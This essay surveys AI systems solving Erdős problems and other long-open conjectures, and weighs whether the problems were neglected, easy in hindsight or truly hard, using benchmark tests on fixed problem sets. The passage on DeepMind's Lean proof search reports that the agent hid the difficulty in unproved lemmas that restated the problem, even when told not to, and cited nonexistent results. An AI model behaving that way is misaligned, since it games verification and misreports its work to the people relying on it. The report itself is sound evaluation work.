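The earlier solution to Erdős problem #397 was harder to find because it wasn't in a research paper, so searching journals for Erdős's name would not have turned it up. GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem in January 2026 and Aristotle formalised the proof. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the same problem had been the third on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

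An examiner had thought the question suitable for talented school students under time pressure. The examiner's judgment is better evidence of difficulty than the question's age is, because the examiner knew a solution and had a reason to judge how hard it was to find. The mathematician Joseph Myers had already argued, in the same Zulip Chat Archive discussion as Bloom, that the easier unsolved problems overlap a good deal with the harder competition problems.

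### Problem #728

The next problem that Barreto and Price tackled, #728, seems to have been open. It comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus, and it concerns factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Suppose that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

The question asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be.

Without further conditions, the question has trivial answers. For example, if b = n, the two products are identical and the gap is a, which can be arbitrarily large. The wording on the site left unclear which conditions make the question interesting, so someone has to decide.

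Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how the site's users settled the matter. On 4 January Barreto posted a proof of one version, which Aristotle had formalised from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The users discussed what Erdős must have wanted and agreed this was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the users had identified, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof. Some users thought a human observation had helped, but Barreto explained that it had not, and Tao vouched that the result was the AI systems' own work.

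The theorem requires both a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for a fixed ε below 1/2, which rules out answers like b = n. For any positive constants C₁ < C₂ there are then infinitely many solutions with

C₁ log n < k < C₂ log n

The proof begins by setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from s. To check this, one compares how many times each prime divides the two numbers.

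Kummer's theorem gives the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m), which is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, for example, 13 is 111, and doubling it gives 222 with no carries, so 3 doesn't divide C(26, 13). But 14 is 112, and doubling it produces three carries, so 3 divides C(28, 14) exactly three times. The number of times p divides C(m + k, k) is at most the most times it divides any one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k.

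The task is therefore to find an m that produces many carries for every prime at once, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. Only primes up to 2k can cause a failure. For these primes, the digits of m behave much like random ones. Between a third and a half of the digits are large enough to force a carry, so only a tiny fraction of the possible m have too few carries. Divisibility by an unusually high prime power is also rare. When M is large enough, the failures added up over all these primes still leave some m between M and 2M that works.

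A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one here but found only closely related results. In 2015 Carl Pomerance had used the same kind of argument about carries to show that, for each fixed k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. Users wrote to Pomerance, who replied on 11 January that he could probably get a similar result by adding one lemma to his argument. That lemma was also a step in the AI proof. By 27 January he had written up the extension, with some constants slightly better than those in Sothanaphan's general theorem. Meanwhile, AI systems had solved #729 and #401, which can both be solved by modifying the same argument.

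Tao called #728 a milestone, with several qualifications. The solution was "more or less" autonomous, after feedback on a first attempt. It answered the question as the site's users had reconstructed it, and similar results by similar methods already existed.

The problem was 50 years old, but its age is poor evidence of difficulty because there is little sign that anyone worked on it. The search found several papers on related questions about binomial coefficients but no partial result on this one. Nobody had even settled exactly what the question was, which suggests that few people had worked on it for long. Private attempts may have gone unrecorded, so "barely tried" is an inference. It is still a more likely explanation than fifty years of failure, because a specialist could handle the problem by modifying an existing proof.

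### The easy end of a long list

Tao has offered a general explanation for these cases. The Erdős problems include a long tail that mathematicians have neglected. It takes little effort to run AI systems on all of them, and the ones they solve are naturally the easiest. The solved problems needed unusually little work, but they are about as old as the ones that remain open.

On 17 January, Tao (2026) estimated the true success rate of AI tools on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". He based this on a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that recorded failures as well as successes. With over 600 open problems, that rate still yields roughly 6 to 12 solutions. Tao wrote that the AI contributions were overwhelmingly to problems near the easy end of the difficulty range, and that the tools could not yet solve the median Erdős problem.

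An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose there are 600 open problems, all of them 50 years old. Thirty are easy and have gone unsolved only because nobody tried them, and an AI system solves each with probability 0.3. The other 570 are hard, and it solves each with probability 0.001. The expected number of solutions is

30 × 0.3 + 570 × 0.001 = 9 + 0.57 ≈ 9.6

The overall success rate is 1.6%, in line with Tao's figure. Easy problems make up only 5% of the list but about 94% of those solved. A newspaper report that AI had solved ten problems open for half a century would be accurate, but it would be almost no evidence of the system's chances on an eleventh.

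The sweep also leaves many easy problems unsolved. In the example, about 21 remain scattered among 590 open problems, and each now has another failed attempt on its record. Running one system over the whole collection and keeping what is left is therefore not enough to produce a list of hard problems.

The same selection affects solutions found in the literature. Only a small share of the problems listed as open already had published solutions, but the share was far higher among those that AI systems resolved. Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems found nine forgotten solutions and four new ones. This is unsurprising, because easy problems are more likely to have been solved already, and a model may have seen the solutions in training.

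Tao also started a wiki page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American, drawing on that page, reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved" in the months after October 2025, and that most of this help was a form of literature search. The total therefore mainly reflects how many old papers people had lost track of. The new proofs that needed the least human help were mostly short and used standard techniques, and they were often close to something already in print.

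Some problems on the wiki also don't fit neatly into two columns. Myers listed several ways the label "unsolved" can mislead. A solution may already be in print, or follow almost immediately from a known result. People may have spent little time on the problem, or not known the key fact. The literal statement may be much easier than the intended one. He said all of these could apply to Erdős problems, and #124 alone seems to illustrate at least three.

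Tao's argument explains which problems are solved first, but it doesn't limit which can be solved later. His estimate of what was within reach applied to the systems of January 2026. Problems solved since then include some with a much longer record of attempts, such as #1196 and the unit distance problem.

### Whether the problems only look easy now

A sceptic could object that these problems were judged easy in hindsight, since any problem looks easier once someone has read the proof. Bloom compared #124 to a competition problem after seeing a short solution, and Pomerance found that his methods could handle #728 after others told him about the AI's proof. If mathematicians call a problem "hard" until a machine solves it and "low-hanging fruit" afterwards, no AI result could count as evidence that AI can solve hard problems.

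The objection has some force, especially for #124. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li wrote a paper about closely related questions in 1996 and did not mention the easy argument. Bloom found this strange and treated it as weak evidence that they had overlooked it. If four experts working on sums of powers missed a one-paragraph proof, it was harder to find than it is to read. But they may have known the proof and thought it too obvious to include. Their paper was about the harder version, so they had no particular reason to answer the easier one.

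But the objection barely applies to the problems with earlier solutions. Pommerenke's side comment dates from 1961, Erdős's resolution of #333 from 1977 and the Chinese test from 2012. These dates don't depend on how hard the problems seem to anyone in 2026. A problem may well have been hard for the person who first solved it, but the solution shows that it was within human reach, and the years since then don't count as years of failure.

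The dispute over #124 and #728 is partly about two different claims, that people neglected the problems and that the problems were easy. Hindsight can distort judgments of how much work a problem needs without affecting claims about whether people tried it. If nobody tried #124 between 1997 and 2025, its age is no evidence of difficulty, even if the proof took real ingenuity. Bloom's admission that he hadn't tried the problem is about his own conduct, so knowing the proof doesn't make it less believable, but it covers only one mathematician.

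Settling the question would take evidence recorded before the solution appeared, ideally dated notes of attempts. The comment pages on Bloom's site have supplied a few since August 2025. According to Sawhney and Sellke, #339 had attracted some discussion there before GPT-5 found its solution. Most pages had much less. Quanta Magazine describes a typical one as having perhaps a single comment that gave an example or remarked on how hard the problem looked. Such remarks are at least free of hindsight, and someone could check how often the problems that looked hard were later solved.

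Ratings made in advance would be better still. Suppose specialists went through 600 open problems, marked the 100 they thought most likely to be easy, and sealed the list. If an AI system then solved ten of the problems and eight were on the list, when chance would put fewer than two there on average, specialists would have been able to recognise the easy problems beforehand. If the ten were spread evenly over the 600, the result would support the sceptic's view that experts can tell a problem was easy only after someone has solved it.

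The 68 difficult problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark come close to this, since Bloom picked them while they were all open. But testing his judgement would require comparing them with problems he left out.

Researchers could also test directly whether a problem seems easy only in hindsight. They could take an AI proof that has not yet been announced, give only the problem statement to several specialists who haven't seen the proof, and record how far each gets in a week. Mixing in some problems that are still unsolved would keep the specialists from guessing that a short proof exists, which would be a large hint. If most of them solved the problem within the week, hindsight could not explain why it seemed easy.

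## Heavily attempted problems that were solved after all

Problems such as #124 and #728 stayed open because they were neglected, but specialists had worked for decades on some other old problems that were solved only recently. For those problems, we need to ask what the failed attempts had in common.

Once a problem is solved, the people who failed to solve it will always seem to have shared a blind spot, because they all lacked the idea that eventually worked. This is informative only if they also shared something specific that the successful solver gave up, such as a first step, a tool or a belief about the answer.

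### Short proofs by people

Mathematicians were finding short solutions to heavily attempted problems before AI systems could help.

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy posed the sensitivity conjecture in 1992 about functions that take n yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that could each change the answer on their own. They conjectured that sensitivity is never vastly smaller than several more elaborate measures of complexity. Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial turned this into a question about the corners of an n-dimensional cube. They asked whether any choice of more than half of the 2^n corners must include a corner whose number of chosen neighbours is at least a fixed power of n. For 27 years the best proven bound grew only like the logarithm of n.

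Hao Huang answered yes in 2019, after returning to the problem on and off for about seven years. The core of his proof takes about two pages. A standard way to study such a network is to write a table with a 1 wherever two corners are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, then compute its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the table stretches space in different directions. Keeping only the rows and columns of the chosen corners gives a smaller table. Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as the smaller table's largest eigenvalue. By a 19th-century theorem, that eigenvalue is at least the lowest one in the top half of the full table's eigenvalues. For the ordinary table, this lower bound is 0 or 1, which is too small to help. Huang changed some of the 1s to −1s so that half of the full table's eigenvalues became √n and the other half −√n. The same argument then showed that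 some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

The Gaussian correlation inequality was stated in its general form in 1972. Suppose a random point follows a bell-shaped distribution in any number of dimensions, and two convex shapes are both symmetric about its centre. Then the chance of landing in both shapes is at least the product of the chances of landing in each. Loren Pitt proved the two-dimensional case in 1977, and some statisticians worked on the general case for at least 30 years. Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved it in 2014. He rewrote the claim in terms of two groups of random quantities, let the correlation between the groups grow from zero, and used a classical tool, the Laplace transform, to show that the probability never falls. He published in a little-known journal, and few specialists noticed for more than a year.

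A knot is slice if it forms the edge of a smooth disc that extends into a fourth dimension. By 2018 mathematicians had determined whether each knot with up to 12 crossings was slice, except for one, which John Conway had described around 1970. The Conway knot closely resembles a slice knot, and the standard tests could not show that it wasn't slice too. Lisa Piccirillo, then a graduate student, heard about the problem at a conference in 2018 and solved it within a week. She built another knot that is slice exactly when the Conway knot is, and an existing test showed that the new knot is not slice, so the Conway knot isn't either.

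Experts had failed to solve these problems for between 27 and almost 50 years. Their failures were good evidence that the usual approaches did not work, but poor evidence of what people could do, since Huang and Royen relied mainly on tools that their predecessors also had. The test Piccirillo used dates from the 2000s, so the first thirty years of failed attempts were not evidence about whether her method would work.

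Such cases may be unusual. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) collects comments from nine mathematicians on an AI result discussed below. One of them, Daniel Litt, cites Huang's proof as a precedent. He thinks well-known problems have rarely had short, clever solutions, but suspects that mathematicians will soon find quite a few more.

### Sixty years from the same first step

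A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The primes are an example, and so are the numbers with exactly two prime factors. Mathematicians measure the size of a primitive set A by the sum

f(A) = sum of 1/(a log a) over all a in A

In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of A is at least x, then f(A) is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows (Erdős problem #1196).

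Mathematicians had certainly tried to prove Erdős's conjecture #1196, on primitive sets. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had been publishing on these sets for seven years and had already proved another of Erdős's conjectures about them, but his best upper bound for #1196 was about 1.399. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture in an autonomous run. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026), whose eight authors include Lichtman and Tao, rewrites the proof and develops its method.

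The proof uses chains of numbers in which each number divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. A primitive set A contains at most one number from any such chain. Suppose a random process generates these chains and visits each number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The average number of members of A that it visits is then close to f(A) and can't exceed 1. Finding a suitable process is therefore enough to prove the conjecture.

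Alexeev and colleagues find one particular process implicit in much of the earlier literature, from a 1935 paper by Erdős to Lichtman's own work. It always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. The new method chooses the divisor at random. It divides n by q with probability

Λ(q) / log n

where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12 the process goes to 6 or to 3 with probability log 2/log 12 each, or about 28%, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or about 44%. The probabilities always add up to 1 because of a textbook identity, by which the values of Λ(q) for all the divisors of n add up to log n. If the process runs in the opposite direction, starting at 1 and multiplying, it visits a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), as the argument requires.

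The old first step could not have proved the conjectured limit on its own, because it works equally well for a broader class of sets, for which that limit is too low by a factor of about 1.78. When every paper starts from the same step, the number of independent attempts is much smaller than the number of papers.

The company Math Inc. formalised a version of the proof in Lean, so there is little doubt that it is correct. People found further uses for the method within weeks. With varying amounts of AI help, Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove #1217, to give a shorter proof of the conjecture Lichtman had already proved, and to prove a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long seen as unifying the area. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer #858.

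### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Noga Alon writes in the collection of comments that he believes every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem.

Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. Erdős did better with a square grid. On a large grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 8 others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and you can swap the two numbers or change their signs. It has 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. Here 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime of the right kind (one that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4) doubles the count. If you choose a good distance and rescale the grid so that this distance becomes 1, you get at least

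n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory. Erdős's grid can be treated as the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Here the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and the choice between the two factors produces extra points at the same distance. Using more primes gives more choices but also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to grow.

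The model's construction avoids this trade-off by keeping the primes fixed and changing the number system. Adding a root of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions gives a number field, whose degree is roughly its number of dimensions. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair gives a separate choice, so the number of steps of length 1 grows exponentially with f. The construction projects points from a lattice in this many-dimensional system onto the plane.

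Alon and colleagues show why this is enough. The number of points N is at most C^f for some constant C, and on average each point has at least c^f others at distance 1, for some c > 1. Setting ε = log c/log C gives c^f ≥ N^ε, so the number of pairs is at least

½ · N^(1+ε)

and ε stays the same however large N becomes. The gain disappears if the lattice gets too sparse or if unique factorisation fails too badly as the degree increases. To prevent this, the proof uses infinite towers of fields whose existence follows from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s.

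In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent 1 + ε is only about 1 + 6 × 10^(−38), but that is enough to refute the conjecture. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of the best exponent that began on 21 May, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin had raised the exponent to 1.014114 by 27 May.

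The disproof has also passed a nearly complete formal check. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two separate Lean versions, one of 14,831 lines and one of about 33,000, which assume only the same two theorems from the earlier literature.

### Why the experts missed it

Most of them expected the conjecture to be true. Erdős consistently believed it, although he offered $300 in 1982, and later $500, for either a proof or a disproof. Bloom thinks most of the human effort therefore probably went into trying to prove it. Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Senger's paper is a rare record of an unsuccessful attempt. He worked mainly between 2015 and 2021 on improving the upper bound of n^(4/3), got stuck, and released his notes only after the AI result revived interest. As with Erdős's problem about subset sums, such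 attempts are weak evidence of how hard the counterexample was to find.

Bloom lists four conditions for solving the problem. A good mathematician had to spend significant time on it, try seriously to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that existing results would finish the argument. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians spent significant time on the problem. If one in ten tried seriously to disprove it, one in ten of those explored other number fields, and one in ten of those knew the theory, only one would have met all four conditions.

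Even that person could easily have given up. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take more and more of its points. This gives essentially the same bound as the grid whichever field you choose, so there was no sign that a sequence of ever larger fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample in families of number fields at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, but he worked on it only briefly and kept the degree bounded. He had considered letting the degree grow but found the idea "very scary", because such arguments take a long time and often fail.

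Gowers uses the case to discuss a way of measuring difficulty that doesn't depend on age. He and his colleagues ask how many bits of hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If k bits of hints are enough, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible hint sequences. A proof that needs 10 bits of hints requires a search through about a thousand sequences, and one that needs 30 bits requires a search through about a billion.

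For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is nominally one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers argues that it should count for more because it would have surprised people. By the usual formula for surprise, log₂(1/p), it would be 4.3 bits for someone who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false. A later hint would be to let the degree of the fields increase while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short. He thinks Guth and Katz's celebrated proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances would have needed considerably more help.

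This measure is still informal, and nobody can compute it for a problem without a known proof. But it explains how experts can fail to solve a problem for eighty years and then find its solution easy to follow. A reader of the proof gets all the hints at once, so reading it tests only t.

### Other famous problems

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant measures how much the map expands or shrinks volume near each point. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-dimensional counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5. Liu describes it as a map of degree 7 that sends different points to the same place, which rules out any inverse. A check in Isabelle, a proof assistant, confirmed the counterexample within a day. The two-dimensional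 case, which matters most to experts, is still open.

Adamczewski and Bloom group #146 and #183 with the unit distance problem because both were famous and had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. The first is about how many links a network can have if it avoids a given sparse pattern. The second is about how quickly a Ramsey number for triangles grows with the number of colours. Bloom, who works in a neighbouring area, accepts that AI has solved both. His acceptance is some evidence that the solutions are correct, but it isn't equivalent to a public formal check.

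The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. There is a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

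A Lean proof of about 230,000 lines exists, but there is no agreement on what it establishes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the prize problem as solved, and the official description of the problem allows a smooth force. Liu stresses that the unforced problem is different, and reports a dispute over whether the Lean statement matches the informal claim. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a breakdown without any force, but this remains unconfirmed as of December 2026. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

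Some of this work builds directly on human research. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved, with considerable AI help, a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Tao called it a remarkable achievement and credited the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each group answered one problem and all the results were correct, the success rate would be about 9%.

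Not all of OpenAI's manuscripts are correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and saw that only one had a Lean proof. Liu estimates that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and says that a checking tool he helped to develop found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts in one comparison. As of December 2026, each manuscript therefore has to be judged on its own.

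The Riemann hypothesis is the most heavily attempted problem on this list. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their predicted frequency. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes his own checks with Lean's kernel and an independently written one, neither of which found an error.

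This proof has stronger formal evidence than most of the other results here, but people understand it less well. Alpöge concedes he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Rubinstein's readable account, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove.

### Within human reach or beyond it

These results could mean that people were always capable of solving the problems, or that AI systems can now solve problems that people could not have solved.

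People absorbed the unit distance result quickly, which favours the first view. Alon and colleagues gave a complete proof in only a few pages, at the level of a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Sawin improved the exponent within days. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine commentators, believes that people with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and worked for about as long as they spent studying the AI proof.

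Wood's imaginary team would have had a lot of help, because its instructions would have included Gowers's first hint and whoever chose its members would have had to know that the problem needed number theorists. Wood accepts that without the AI proof nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a team. Tsimerman briefly tried the problem, starting with the first hint and with number fields, and still failed.

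Alon's comments support the second view, since he says AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Liu reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which Anthropic announced days after OpenAI's. Both systems apparently found what people had missed for eighty years. This would be more impressive if we knew that Mythos had no hint that the conjecture was false.

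Alon's remark is only about what people had done, and they could probably have found the solutions to #1196 and the unit distance problem. Both solutions combine results that were already in print, both have short proofs, and in both cases we can name the habit or belief that kept people away. The AI systems were still better at finding these proofs, because they could put effort into approaches that people thought unpromising.

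The Riemann hypothesis is a stronger candidate for a problem beyond human reach. Tao said in March 2026 that solving it would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The length of the first proof is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. A person, Alpöge, also chose the approach by steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps.

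A human proof may also exist. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. A correct proof would show that a person could solve the problem without AI after 167 years of failed attempts, but if the draft is wrong, we still won't know whether that was possible.

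## Tests of AI systems on fixed sets of open problems

Most of the AI solutions described so far became known through announcements, which give the number of problems solved but usually not the number tried.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, frames the dispute over AI's mathematical ability as a question of which AI tools can do which research tasks, at what expense, with how much human supervision and with what success rate. Public evidence seldom gives these details. Tao says that failures go unreported and that people often don't disclose the number of attempts and the computing used, the amount of human help, or how much of the solution was already in the literature (usually called contamination). Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely try the same problems under the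 same conditions, so nobody can tell which is better or when models first became able to solve a given problem.

A few developers now publish the total number of problems they tried. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, for example, came from roughly 4,000 problems. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts on open questions taken from research papers. Such totals are more informative if the testers fixed the list of problems in advance, limited each attempt and reported every outcome. Four tests come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

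### A week on 700 problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they checked the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose. Aletheia's own verifier rejected most of them and left 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians then found 137 of these fundamentally flawed, 12 too ambiguous to grade and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 answered a different, often trivial question, because the listed statement was flawed or Aletheia had misread a term.

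Accounts differ on how many of those 13 problems Aletheia solved on its own. Liu and *LeanMarathon* (2026) both report four, which would leave nine that people had already solved. The paper by Feng and colleagues reports five, with eight already solved.

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved a whole problem for the first time | #652, #1051 |
| Solved one part of a problem for the first time | #654, #935, #1040 |
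| Found a solution, but people then found an earlier one in print | #397, #659, #1089 |
| Found the published solution | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

Feng and colleagues regard their count of five new solutions as an upper limit. They had once counted nine, but the number fell as they and outside experts searched the literature, which took them longer than any other step. Others report four, possibly because another of the solutions was found in the literature.

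The success rate is therefore 1.9% if all 13 problems count as successes, 0.7% if only the five with something new count, and 0.3% if only the two that Aletheia solved completely count. These figures leave out any correct proofs among the 488 answers that the verifier rejected.

The team's experts thought that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and #652 follows immediately from published results. They thought #1051 was slightly less trivial. In that problem, Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational if its terms shrink fast enough, and related papers had not fully answered the question. Feng and colleagues concluded that the 13 problems Aletheia helped to settle had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty", but the sweep can't show why the others are still open.

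### Nine of 353 formal statements

DeepMind's second test used Lean to grade the proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of another DeepMind agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in a public library. In each episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote part of a proof, read Lean's error messages and revised its work. Several copies of the model shared their most promising drafts, and they could pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, a system DeepMind had trained to prove theorems in Lean. The search stopped after 3,000 episodes if it had found no proof. The agent proved nine of the 353 statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

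The statements come from a collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which deliberately includes easier variants of open problems. These variants help catch mistakes, because if someone disproves an easy variant that ought to be true, a definition in the Lean statement is probably wrong. However, their inclusion also means that proving a statement may not settle the open problem it belongs to.

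The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of these (#26, #125, #152 and #846) as unambiguously settled. Of the other three:

- #12 has three parts, and the agent settled two.
- #138 is about van der Waerden numbers. The k-th one, W(k), is the length at which any two-colouring of 1, 2, 3 and so on must contain k equally spaced numbers of one colour. The agent proved that the gaps between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit, which Erdős had also asked. The main question, whether W(k) grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power k, is still open.
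- #741 asks in its first part whether a set can be split in two in a way that preserves a property called positive density. Density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share may never settle down as the numbers grow, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower version. The agent disproved the claim for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, while the lower version remains open. Bloom's site lists #741 as solved.

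Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a sample of the failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into a supporting lemma that restated the problem in other words, then left the lemma unproved, even when they told it not to. For several problems it relied on "known" results that did not exist. Lean rejected all of these arguments, though a hurried human grader might have accepted some of them.

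A simpler agent, without AlphaProof or shared drafts, later proved the same nine statements but cost more on the hardest ones. Nobody ran it on the 344 failures, so its success on the nine doesn't show that it would have done as well on the full set.

The same team tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which records patterns people have noticed in lists of whole numbers. The agent first had to prove that each Lean definition produced the correct first terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that reviewers judged correctly stated and previously unproved, a success rate of 8.9%, compared with 2.5% for the Erdős statements.

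The choice of conjectures may explain much of this difference, because Gemini selected them partly for looking provable. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), which reused the 492 statements to test language models, describes how the DeepMind team chose them. Gemini picked 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, with instructions to prefer ones that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. The team then dropped eight for technical reasons.

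### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen for difficulty

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose the conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems open in August 2026. He took only those whose proof or disproof by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no upper limit on difficulty, and where a problem had several versions he usually took the hardest.

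He also tried to choose conjectures so that settling one would not immediately settle another. The exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of members has a different sum, so a single new idea could conceivably solve several of them.

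Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models worked without human help or internet access, but they had mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. Each had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program checked that the submission proved exactly the official statement and used only Lean's standard axioms.

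A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's score was corrected because its costs had been underestimated. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed a disproof of #1 because it had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because a model working to a budget behaves differently depending on the remaining budget it is shown. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 remaining.

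All of these scores may understate mathematical ability, since a model could find a correct argument but reach the spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

### Five problems and the attempts behind them

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different configurations, and these solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The table includes the successes from the main test.

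| Problem | Earlier history | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
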